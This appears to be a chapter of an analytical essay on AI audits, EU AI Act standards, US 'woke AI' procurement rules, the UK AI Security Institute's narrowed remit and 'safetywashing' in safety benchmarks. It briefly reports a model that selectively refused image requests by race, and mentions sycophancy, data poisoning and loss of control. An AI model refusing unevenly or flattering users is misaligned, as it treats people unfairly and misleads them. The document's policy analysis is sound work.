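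Employers have a reason not to publish unfavourable audits. A low impact ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but it could become evidence in a discrimination case. If each day counts as one violation, the maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. A rule that requires only disclosure may therefore produce a misleading collection of favourable audits. The collection has grown slowly. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024.

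Requiring employers to publish audit results raises the ethical question of whether applicants have a right to see them and the social-scientific question of which results employers will hide. Applicants also need something to compare the results with. No law requires employers to disclose the biases of their human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.67 might end up with a more biased recruiter.

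### Remedy and enforcement

Once an audit finds a problem, somebody has to choose a response, such as retraining the tool, banning it, compensating the people it rejected or doing nothing. Engineers can say what retraining would achieve, but whether rejected applicants deserve compensation is an ethical and legal question. Local Law 144 doesn't specify a response and punishes only failures to audit, publish and notify.

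Enforcement of even these duties was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department responsible had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

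According to the Comptroller, the two sets of auditors disagreed because the department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some disagreements between auditors come from careless work rather than different values, and better procedures can fix those without anyone settling an ethical question.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a bigger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement should produce more published audits, including some with unfavorable results, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't require an employer to replace a biased tool.

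### Approval by audit

People may treat a passed audit as approval of the whole product. Suppose an employer buys software that predicts which applicants are likely to join a union and rejects them. If it rejects men and women of every race at the same rate, its impact ratio is perfect, and the employer can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor found no sign of bias by race or sex. Someone who thinks the software should not exist may think the audit made matters worse.

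Michael Power, a professor of accounting, criticised the spread of auditing more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and that organisations change what they do to make it easier to audit. Audits can then provide a lot of reassurance but little information about how well the organisation performs. An AI audit at Akula and Garibay's lowest level of access is open to this criticism, because the auditor sees only checklists, and a developer could complete every item and still produce a bad model.

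An auditor could answer that a report is honest if it states exactly what it tested, and that auditors are not responsible for the employer's advertising. This is a reasonable defence of careful reports, and some auditors are careful. Gerchick et al. note that even people who have carried out audits under Local Law 144 have argued that these audits do not fully evaluate hiring tools. *Null Compliance* uses "disparate impact audit" or "study" instead of the law's term, "bias audit", because the tests measure one kind of bias against a few groups.

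A more accurate name would remove some of the false reassurance, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the union-detecting software and wants the auditor to consider whether the product is acceptable at all. An auditor could do that, but would then be applying a wider ethical criterion, and employers and applicants might reasonably ask who had authorised it.

### Auditing robustness

Robustness looks like a more promising subject for a purely technical audit, because it concerns whether a system keeps working when conditions change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. After reading the raters' comments, the team added a 44th requirement about components from outside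 suppliers.

On this account, an audit starts with a precise claim that specifies the system, the conditions it will operate under and the result that counts as acceptable. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier stays at least 90% accurate when pictures contain a specified amount of random noise. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

Many of the requirements are technical, such as checking the test data for errors and trying deliberate attacks. But the list also includes involving people exposed to the system's failures, and drawing on social and legal expertise where the assessment requires it. Auditors should also write down how robustness might conflict with fairness, privacy and other properties, and how their assumptions about these conflicts affect their conclusions.

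Whether this makes ethics part of the method depends on what the affected people do. They can help decide whether 90% accuracy is good enough, which is an ethical contribution to the criterion. This doesn't change the measurement. If the classifier labels 91 of 100 noisy pictures correctly, its measured accuracy is 91%, whoever takes part. Affected people can also supply facts. A wheelchair user may know that delivery robots get stuck at a certain kind of kerb, which even an engineer who cares only about robustness would want to know. So including affected people on the list isn't enough to show that ethics is part of the measurement.

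Ethics is more likely to enter into the auditor's final judgement. A score of 91 out of 100 is weak evidence that the true accuracy is at least 90%, because the extra point could easily be luck. To be 95% confident, an auditor who kept measuring 91% would need to test more than 2,000 pictures. As Rudner argued, whether to demand that much evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. The auditor has to make that judgement if the criterion asks for "sufficient" evidence, but if it specifies 95% confidence, the person who wrote it has already made the judgement and the auditor only has to calculate.

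The survey can't show whether the ethical requirements are necessary or just good practice, because it measured whether people in the field approved of them, and only about 8% of those invited replied. Nobody has yet tested how well the list works in real audits. An auditor who ignored the affected people could still verify the claim about noisy pictures correctly, which suggests that consulting them is good practice rather than a necessity for verification. Consulting them is closer to a necessity when auditors choose which claim to verify, because a developer choosing alone might pick one that is easy to meet and irrelevant to the people at risk.

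The same distinction applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Under Anterola and colleagues' 2026 proposal for shared thresholds, an independent auditor could confirm that a company had run the simulated cyberattack the required number of times and counted the successes honestly. Others would still have to judge how many attempts are enough and how much harm is tolerable. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had met its own demand for "a compelling argument" would have to decide personally how much reassurance the public deserves.

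## Conforming to technical standards

An auditor needs a criterion, and for many AI systems sold in Europe it will come from a technical standard. Standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements, such as how to test a helmet or encrypt a message. They look like one of the more technical parts of safety work, partly because engineers write much of the text. Companies can usually choose whether to follow them, but the European Union's AI Act gives some standards legal force, and this has started a dispute about who should write them.

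### How conformity works

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on the providers (makers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It describes in general terms what these systems must achieve and leaves the detail to others:

1. The Act states a requirement, for example that a system must be appropriately accurate.
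2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write a standard that fills in the detail.
3. A committee of experts called JTC 21 drafts the standard, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the result. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and if so puts it forward for listing in the EU's Official Journal.

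Once listed, the document is a harmonised standard. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider may ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but with more work and more legal risk. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore predicted, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the real rule-making would happen in the standards.

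### The words that need a judgement

Three articles of the Act matter most here. Each contains some terms that engineers can mostly settle by looking at the system and others that they can't:

| Article | Mostly technical | Needs an ethical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 9, on risk management | Known risks; consistent performance | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable"; an "appropriate balance" among measures |
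| 10, on data | Where the data came from; gaps in it | "Appropriate measures" against bias; "sufficiently representative" data |
| 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measured accuracy; resistance to listed attacks | An "appropriate level" of each |

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers must reduce these risks as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has done everything feasible, and the tool still wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants who have a speech impediment. Testing can measure that rate but can't determine whether it is acceptable. The article also requires providers to set their metrics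 and thresholds before testing, but leaves them to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another.

The Commission's original proposal was stricter and required "any" remaining risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and recommended judging risks by what is reasonable, comparing costs with benefits, and giving the people affected a bigger role. The final text partly matches these recommendations. It covers only "relevant" remaining risks, and only those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying information. This is more manageable, but applying "reasonably" requires another judgement, about how much a company should spend to protect other people.

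Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. An engineer can ask a lawyer which discrimination is prohibited, since legislators and courts have already made many of the necessary judgements. But the article doesn't specify a measure of fairness, and the popular measures conflict. *Standardised bias* points out that the article leaves much of the technical detail to standard-setting.

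Even "sufficiently representative" has at least two meanings. If 1% of a country's job applicants belong to an ethnic minority, a dataset of 10,000 applicants with 100 from that minority matches its share exactly, which will satisfy someone who wants an accurate picture of the applicants. But 100 examples may be too few for the tool to work as well for that minority as for everyone else, so someone who wants equal performance may ask for 1,000.

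Legislators have already decided when companies may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows this when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not do, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An elected parliament and national governments weighed privacy against equal treatment and published the result, so engineers who follow the rule don't have to weigh them again from scratch.

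Article 15 is the most technical of the three. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* lists attacks that a system may need to resist, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also partly separates measurement from judgement. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If a tumour detector is declared to find 94% of tumours, a hospital can decide whether that is enough. But the law also requires the level of accuracy to be "appropriate", so a regulator may have to decide whether 94% is enough too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in similar ones for general-purpose models.

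### Late standards and later deadlines

The standards have taken longer than planned. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Consensus matters more here than in most committees because agreement among many different interests is a large part of the case for letting a private body write the standards.

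The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending regulation adopted in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The late standards were one of the regulation's stated reasons for the delay.

By late 2026, the main standards had reached these stages:

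| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, listed on 14 October |
| EN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft, out for comment from 7 May |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft, out for comment from 7 May |
| EN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | English draft dated November |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its listing. The standard covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work, so the first standard to be ready is the one that has the least to do with how much harm is acceptable.

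### Who sits on the committee

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt set out the critics' case in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Applying ideas such as fairness means answering hard ethical questions, and they see two ways a standards body might go wrong. It could answer the questions itself, although it has little democratic authority and the technical language of its discussions keeps most of the public out. Or it could include only what everyone already agrees on, which would make the standards vague and leave the hard questions to developers. They found that one major standards organisation had usually taken the second course.

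In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the JTC 21 committee. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. A complainant had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts, according to a document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

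These figures don't prove that companies got what they wanted. National bodies cast the formal votes, companies disagree with one another, and a committee on testing AI needs members with experience of it. But drafting takes a lot of time, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a disability charity may have nobody to send. Some outside groups do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) covers the drafts and explains which of the Act's requirements each one supports.

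The Act doesn't treat the committee's work as purely technical either. Under Article 40, participants are to ensure a balanced representation of interests and promote investment, innovation and the growth of the European market. Balancing growth against people's rights is ordinary political work. It is more serious here because the resulting standards have legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of those effects, and that the public interest required the disclosure of some standards on toy safety.

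Defenders answer that a standard doesn't have to decide ethical questions. It can prescribe a process, such as testing a hiring tool on each group of applicants, or a disclosure, such as publishing the tool's error rates. A regulator, a court or a legislature can then decide which error rates are too high. This is Jeffrey's division of labour between the scientist and the person who acts on the findings. Laux and his co-authors favour a version of it themselves. They want standards to set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, to inform the people who have the authority to make ethical decisions in a particular place.

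Public officials also keep some control. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". This implies that a standard can be technically sound and still fail to protect people's rights. However, the Commission can use this power only if no standard for the same requirements has been listed and none is likely to be listed soon, and it must repeal its specifications once a standard replaces them. The most effective check is therefore the review before listing, when the Commission is also under pressure to get late standards into use.

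### Testing the defence on a draft standard

The draft standard on risk management, EN 18228, is a good test because it has to deal with the most obviously ethical words in the three articles. According to the scope published by DIN, the German standards body, the standard requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

The defence is half right, because the committee has not decided how much harm Europeans should accept from AI. There is also a sensible technical reason for this: the standard applies to providers of every size and kind, and no single numerical limit could suit both a tool that marks exams and one that controls a power station.

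But the standard leaves the decision to the developer rather than an accountable body. Suppose two companies make hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects qualified disabled applicants 1.8 times as often as other qualified applicants. One company sets a maximum ratio of 1.1, so it has to improve its tool. The other sets a maximum of 2, so it can sell its tool as it is. Both criteria are objective in that anyone could check whether a tool meets them, and both companies have done what the scope requires. The lenient company may still lose a discrimination case, but under the standard it has an advantage over its more careful competitor. This is the outcome Laux and his co-authors feared, in which legislators pass a hard question to a committee, which then passes it to the developer.

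Article 40 may provide a way out, because it grants the presumption of compliance only for requirements that a standard covers. A regulator could argue that a standard that sets no acceptable levels of risk covers the process of risk management, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lenient company would then have no presumption in favour of its ratio of 2, and the regulator or a court could reject it. The contents list of CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, includes an Annex ZA on which of the Act's requirements the standard aims to cover. If the final risk standard has a similar annex, its wording could determine whether the company or the regulator and courts ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

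Disclosure would also help. If the lenient company had to publish its criterion, employers could avoid the tool, and disability groups could ask the regulator why a ratio of 2 was good enough. Ziosi and colleagues point out that organisations set such criteria when they plan their risk management, and that their choices at this stage also determine which harms get attention and whom they consult. Publishing only the final test result would hide those choices.

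The draft on bias raises a different problem because its scope, according to DIN, includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If software screens out people who are likely to join a union, and its maker and the employer want it to, that wording doesn't cover the bias. The standard may still cover it, since the word "includes" leaves room for other biases. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that harm fundamental rights, whatever the provider wants, and European law counts joining a trade union among those rights. Lawmakers have therefore made the ethical judgement on this question, and the standard needs only to avoid narrowing it.

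### The American framework

The United States has no law like the AI Act, and its best-known guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being safe, being secure and resilient, and being "fair – with harmful bias managed". According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations that follow it should specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter. Like the European draft, it doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. This omission is easier to defend in voluntary guidance, because a company that follows it gains no legal presumption that its choice was right.

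In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan did not list harmful bias. The framework's most direct reference to DEI is in its governance advice about the workforce that manages AI risks. NIST could delete that reference and still advise companies to manage harmful bias in their systems.

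Deleting a topic from the framework doesn't change the result of any test, such as one that measures how often a company's chatbot repeats a false rumour. But people use the framework partly as a list of things to look for, so fewer of them will look for a problem it doesn't mention. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still citing the 2023 framework and NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, and many companies had built their own procedures on those documents.

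Leaving misinformation off a list of risks is as much a value judgement as putting it on, though supporters of the change can reasonably say that a technical agency should stay out of political quarrels. Both are judgements about which topics to cover, and even defenders of the value-free ideal allow values to influence those. The episode is also awkward for critics of the European committees, who want people who answer to voters to make the ethical choices, because here an elected government made them. Anyone who dislikes the result has to object to the choice itself, or argue that some protections should not depend on who won the last election.

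### Neutrality as a condition of sale

An executive order of the same month, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

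In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on how to put this into contracts. It tells agencies to ask vendors for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and testing, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors can therefore meet much of the requirement through disclosure, without proving that a model has no political leanings.

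There is a good argument for some requirement of this kind. Public employees serve citizens of every party, and most people would object if a tax office's chatbot recommended a candidate. This argument appeals to fairness between citizens, which is an ethical ideal. A government that buys neutral models for this reason is promoting a value, just as it does when it forbids officials from campaigning at work.

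To enforce the requirement, agencies also need to define neutrality. They could give a model 200 matched pairs of requests, such as essays for higher and lower immigration, and compare how often it refuses each side. People of any party could repeat the test and get the same figures. But someone has to choose the pairs. Few people want a model to argue equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the order's truthfulness requirement would forbid treating the two sides alike in a factual answer. So an agency has to decide which disputes are about facts and which are about politics, and people on opposite sides often disagree about which is which.

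The order's emphasis on intention causes a further difficulty. Suppose the raters who helped train a model mostly shared one political outlook, and the model picked it up without anyone noticing. Its developer has not *intentionally* built in a partisan judgement. A second developer notices a similar slant and retrains its model to remove it, which requires deliberately deciding where the political centre is. The second model may be more even-handed, but its developer has more to justify under the order. The order also names DEI as its only example of a dogma, so a vendor might reasonably conclude that slants in that direction carry more commercial risk than others.

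The order objects to a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. If that account is accurate, the model showed the selective refusal that bias researchers have found in other models. An agency would need to run a fairness test to detect it. The order and NIST's advice on harmful bias may differ on which examples matter most, but finding those examples requires some of the same methods.

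Christiano expected customers to choose among AI systems with different values. The federal government is one of those customers, but a very large one. If a company finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody than a separate one for federal agencies, people who never agreed to the government's idea of neutrality will use a model trained to fit it.

### Standards confined to security

A standard could avoid many of these disputes by covering only security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks what the field should do next, based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society and a workshop of experts. It calls for "technical standards that provide measurable security baselines", along with shared terminology and better methods for connecting what AI can do to its effects on society. None of the ten priorities rated most important is about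 bias or fairness. The ten include encrypting sensitive parts of an AI system while it is running and building tamper-resistant hardware to protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

A baseline of this kind can be quite neutral in content. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its weights encrypted in use without having an opinion on what the model should say about immigration. People can also agree more easily on what counts as failure. If a thief copies the weights, the protection has failed, whereas people can look at the same error rates for two groups and disagree about whether a hiring tool is unfair.

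The level of the baseline still depends on which attackers it assumes, as in any threat model. The agenda's highest priority by importance is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. This strategy involves foreign policy and is not a technical measure.

Limiting a standard to security doesn't settle who should write it either. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They disclose that several recommendations, including those for more security standards and expert attack test specifications, could expand the market for the company's services. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations. The disclosure makes the agenda easier to trust, but Irregular's commercial interest resembles the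 one critics see in JTC 21.

Some assessment schemes and laws already treat security separately. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) has separate chapters for fairness and "safety and security", each with its own analysis of what needs protection, and combines the results in an overall assessment. The EU's 2026 amendments let some high-risk systems satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. A cybersecurity team can therefore do much of its work under rules that were not written specifically for AI.

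iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. Such a standard could make it much harder for an outsider to tamper with either of the two hiring tools. It would protect the careful company's limit of 1.1 and the lenient company's limit of 2 equally well.

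## The case for keeping ethics out of technical defence, and the replies

The British government tried to separate security from ethics inside a public institution, whereas standards bodies can do so by writing two documents. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle explained the change in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), writing that the institute's work doesn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

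### Who has the authority to decide

Kyle didn't explain why the institute's scientists should stay out of that decision, but there is a good democratic argument for it. Engineers who test whether a chatbot helps people make nerve agents are applying a judgement that almost every citizen shares and that is already in law. But engineers who decide that a hiring tool needs equal false positive rates, rather than equally reliable scores, are taking sides in a dispute between citizens. Nobody elected them, and skill at finding flaws in software gives them no special insight into fairness. Their technical reputation could also make the choice harder to challenge, because it would look like a technical finding. On this view, bias matters, but parliaments, courts and equality regulators should deal with it, because they can listen to the people affected and have to answer for the result.

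Kyle's arrangement roughly fits this argument. He assigned work on bias to two other programmes in his department. One supports new remedies for discrimination by AI, and the other covers AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt the technology responsibly. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and gained a criminal misuse team that works with the interior ministry.

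Critics answer that choosing this list was itself a value judgement. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks" and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The list includes fraud but not discrimination, although a person wrongly refused a benefit by a biased system can lose as much money as a scam victim. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the change, and pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

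The critics are right that the list depends on values, so the narrower institute is no more neutral than the broader one was. But the legitimacy argument still holds, because it is about who should choose, and an elected government drew up the list.

A mandate is also stronger when a government is open about what it is changing, because voters can't easily judge a change of priorities that ministers present as a clarification. Kyle said the institute had always had its new priorities, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, found that the institute had examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects.

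Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact answered the legitimacy argument by saying that if the government stops examining the data companies use to train AI, it risks leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. A company has to choose how its chatbot treats different dialects whether or not a public body checks, and its engineers have no more of a mandate than the government's engineers do. Dung's proposal for citizens' panels would at least give the public some input into such choices.

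The programmes to which Kyle assigned bias may also lack the institute's main advantage, access to the most advanced models before their release. That access depends on companies' goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has no legal power to make them share their models. Someone who favours the narrow remit could argue that a company willing to let the institute test whether its model helps with weapons might be less willing to let it publish a verdict on the model's politics.

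By October 2026, the AI Security Institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with Britain's cybersecurity agency on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Its website also features a study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. Measuring how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions is technical work, but deciding when persuasion becomes manipulation, and therefore a security risk, raises some of the questions about free speech that Kyle wanted the institute to avoid.

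The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's job is to test models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to develop voluntary standards with industry.

### Whether ethical terms can become tests

Some engineers who accept that values matter still don't want them on a technical checklist. A company might, for example, require a model to pass ten checks before release. Nine are specific, such as refusing 500 requests for help with a nerve agent, including 300 that experts have disguised. The tenth is that the model must be just. Anyone can see whether the model has passed the first nine, and a failure stops the release. Nobody knows how to run the tenth, so managers either tick it every time or argue about it until the launch date. After a few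 releases, staff have learned that they can talk their way past one check, and they may start trying this with the others.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report a version of this worry, which they call the "Scoping Argument", without taking a side. Critics of AI ethics complain that its recommendations are hard to formalise, and that calls for justice or inclusivity may leave engineers unsure what to change in a model's design or training.

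But a tenth check that the model must be *safe* would be no easier to run. The other nine are precise because somebody has already turned "safe" into a set of requests and a pass mark. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers on AI safety and ethics, and several raised this problem. A student doing technical research said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that their own work had assumed somebody else had done this. An industry researcher called scoring models from 0 to 100 for goodness "totally arbitrary".

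Even with an agreed definition of failure, tests can't show that a general-purpose system is safe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests could do this, because people can put such a system to an unlimited variety of uses. Simple statistics shows part of the difficulty. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, since

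(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 requests, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if it receives a million requests a day. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in a billion requests, engineers would need about three billion tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use, which attackers keep changing. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI systems have no stable failure rate and nobody has a full list of the ways they fail.

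Precision does not separate safety from ethics very neatly either. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio with one line of arithmetic, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model would escape human control. If the company replaced "the model must be just" with "the impact ratio must be at least 0.8", the tenth check would be as easy to run as the other nine.

The real difficulty is getting people to agree on a standard. Nearly everyone thinks a safe model refuses to help with nerve agents, but people who all want a fair hiring tool may want conflicting measures of fairness. The company can still choose one measure and apply it strictly. The objection is a good reason to keep vague items off the checklist, whether they concern ethics or safety.

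### Whether defences outlast a government

A backlash like the one Christiano fears against alignment could also happen in government. Suppose one office tests AI systems for both bias and biological weapons, and a party that considers the bias tests political propaganda wins an election. The party may close the whole office, which would also end the weapons tests, even though it had no objection to them. If separate offices had run the two kinds of tests, only the bias tests would have ended.

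There is some evidence that this happens. Soon after returning to the presidency, Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil liberties as well as technical safeguards. A few weeks later, the United States refused to sign an international declaration at a summit in Paris. The official reason was to avoid excessive regulation, but Meyer reports that many observers thought the declaration's references to inclusive AI and digital divides had guaranteed the refusal. The administration's instructions to NIST are further evidence, although NIST's framework remained in place despite them.

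However, removing the contested topics doesn't always protect the rest. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety", and four months later the American institute was renamed without the word. "Safety" had itself become contentious, even though it covers subjects, such as biological weapons, that both parties take seriously.

Britain's experience is hard to interpret. The institute kept its broad remit for seven months after a Labour government replaced a Conservative one in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been highly effective since 2023, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. Their praise covers about 15 months under the broad remit as well as the time since, so it doesn't show that narrowing the remit helped. No recent British government has been as hostile to work on bias as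 the Trump administration, so nobody knows how the institute would have fared under such a government with its broad remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do see a threat to the institute's access to models, but they attribute it to the institute's reliance on companies' goodwill, which a narrower remit doesn't remove.

Events can also change which risks governments take seriously. Loss of control of AI sounded speculative to many politicians in early 2025 but was a government priority less than two years later. When the institute changed its name, Meyer thought it no longer appeared to be focusing on this risk, though Kyle's statement ten days later did mention risks "from the models themselves". By October 2026 the Cabinet Office was treating loss of control as a danger to hospitals and utilities, and considering whether a cybersecurity bill should cover it. In late November the institute warned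 that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The argument from durability is also only about tactics. It gives someone who cares about both bias and weapons a reason to assign the work to separate offices, as long as each has money and staff, but not a reason to drop the work on bias. Officials who drop that work to avoid a fight are already doing what a hostile government would have demanded.

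### Other work under the name of safety

Broad terms can also make it easy to pass off other work as safety research. The best-known evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether popular safety tests measured anything more than how capable a model was. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting improvements in capabilities as improvements in safety.

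They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Models that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, so the researchers used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single combination of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Here are some of the results, with a higher test score always meaning a safer model:

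| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

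The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure TruthfulQA looked like another test of ability. About half of the safety tests had a similar problem. A company could report progress on truthfulness and ethics just by training a larger model, even though the model now knew more about biological weapons.

Ren and colleagues suggest three ways mislabelling arises. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Companies want to look responsible. And researchers describe their projects as safety work because some funders pay for it. The models in the study are long out of date, so the exact correlations may no longer hold, but these incentives remain.

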